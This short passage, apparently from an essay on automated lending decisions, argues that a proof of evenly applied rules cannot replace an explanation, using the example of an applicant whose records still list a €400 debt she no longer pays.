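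A proof of even treatment can't replace the explanation, because an evenly applied rule can still be a bad one, and the applicant can't object to a rule she has never seen. The proof also doesn't check whether the lender entered the right data. If the records still show the €400 she no longer pays, the proof that the lender applied its rule to those records will still be valid. She will find the mistake only if somebody tells her that debt was one of the reasons for the decision.
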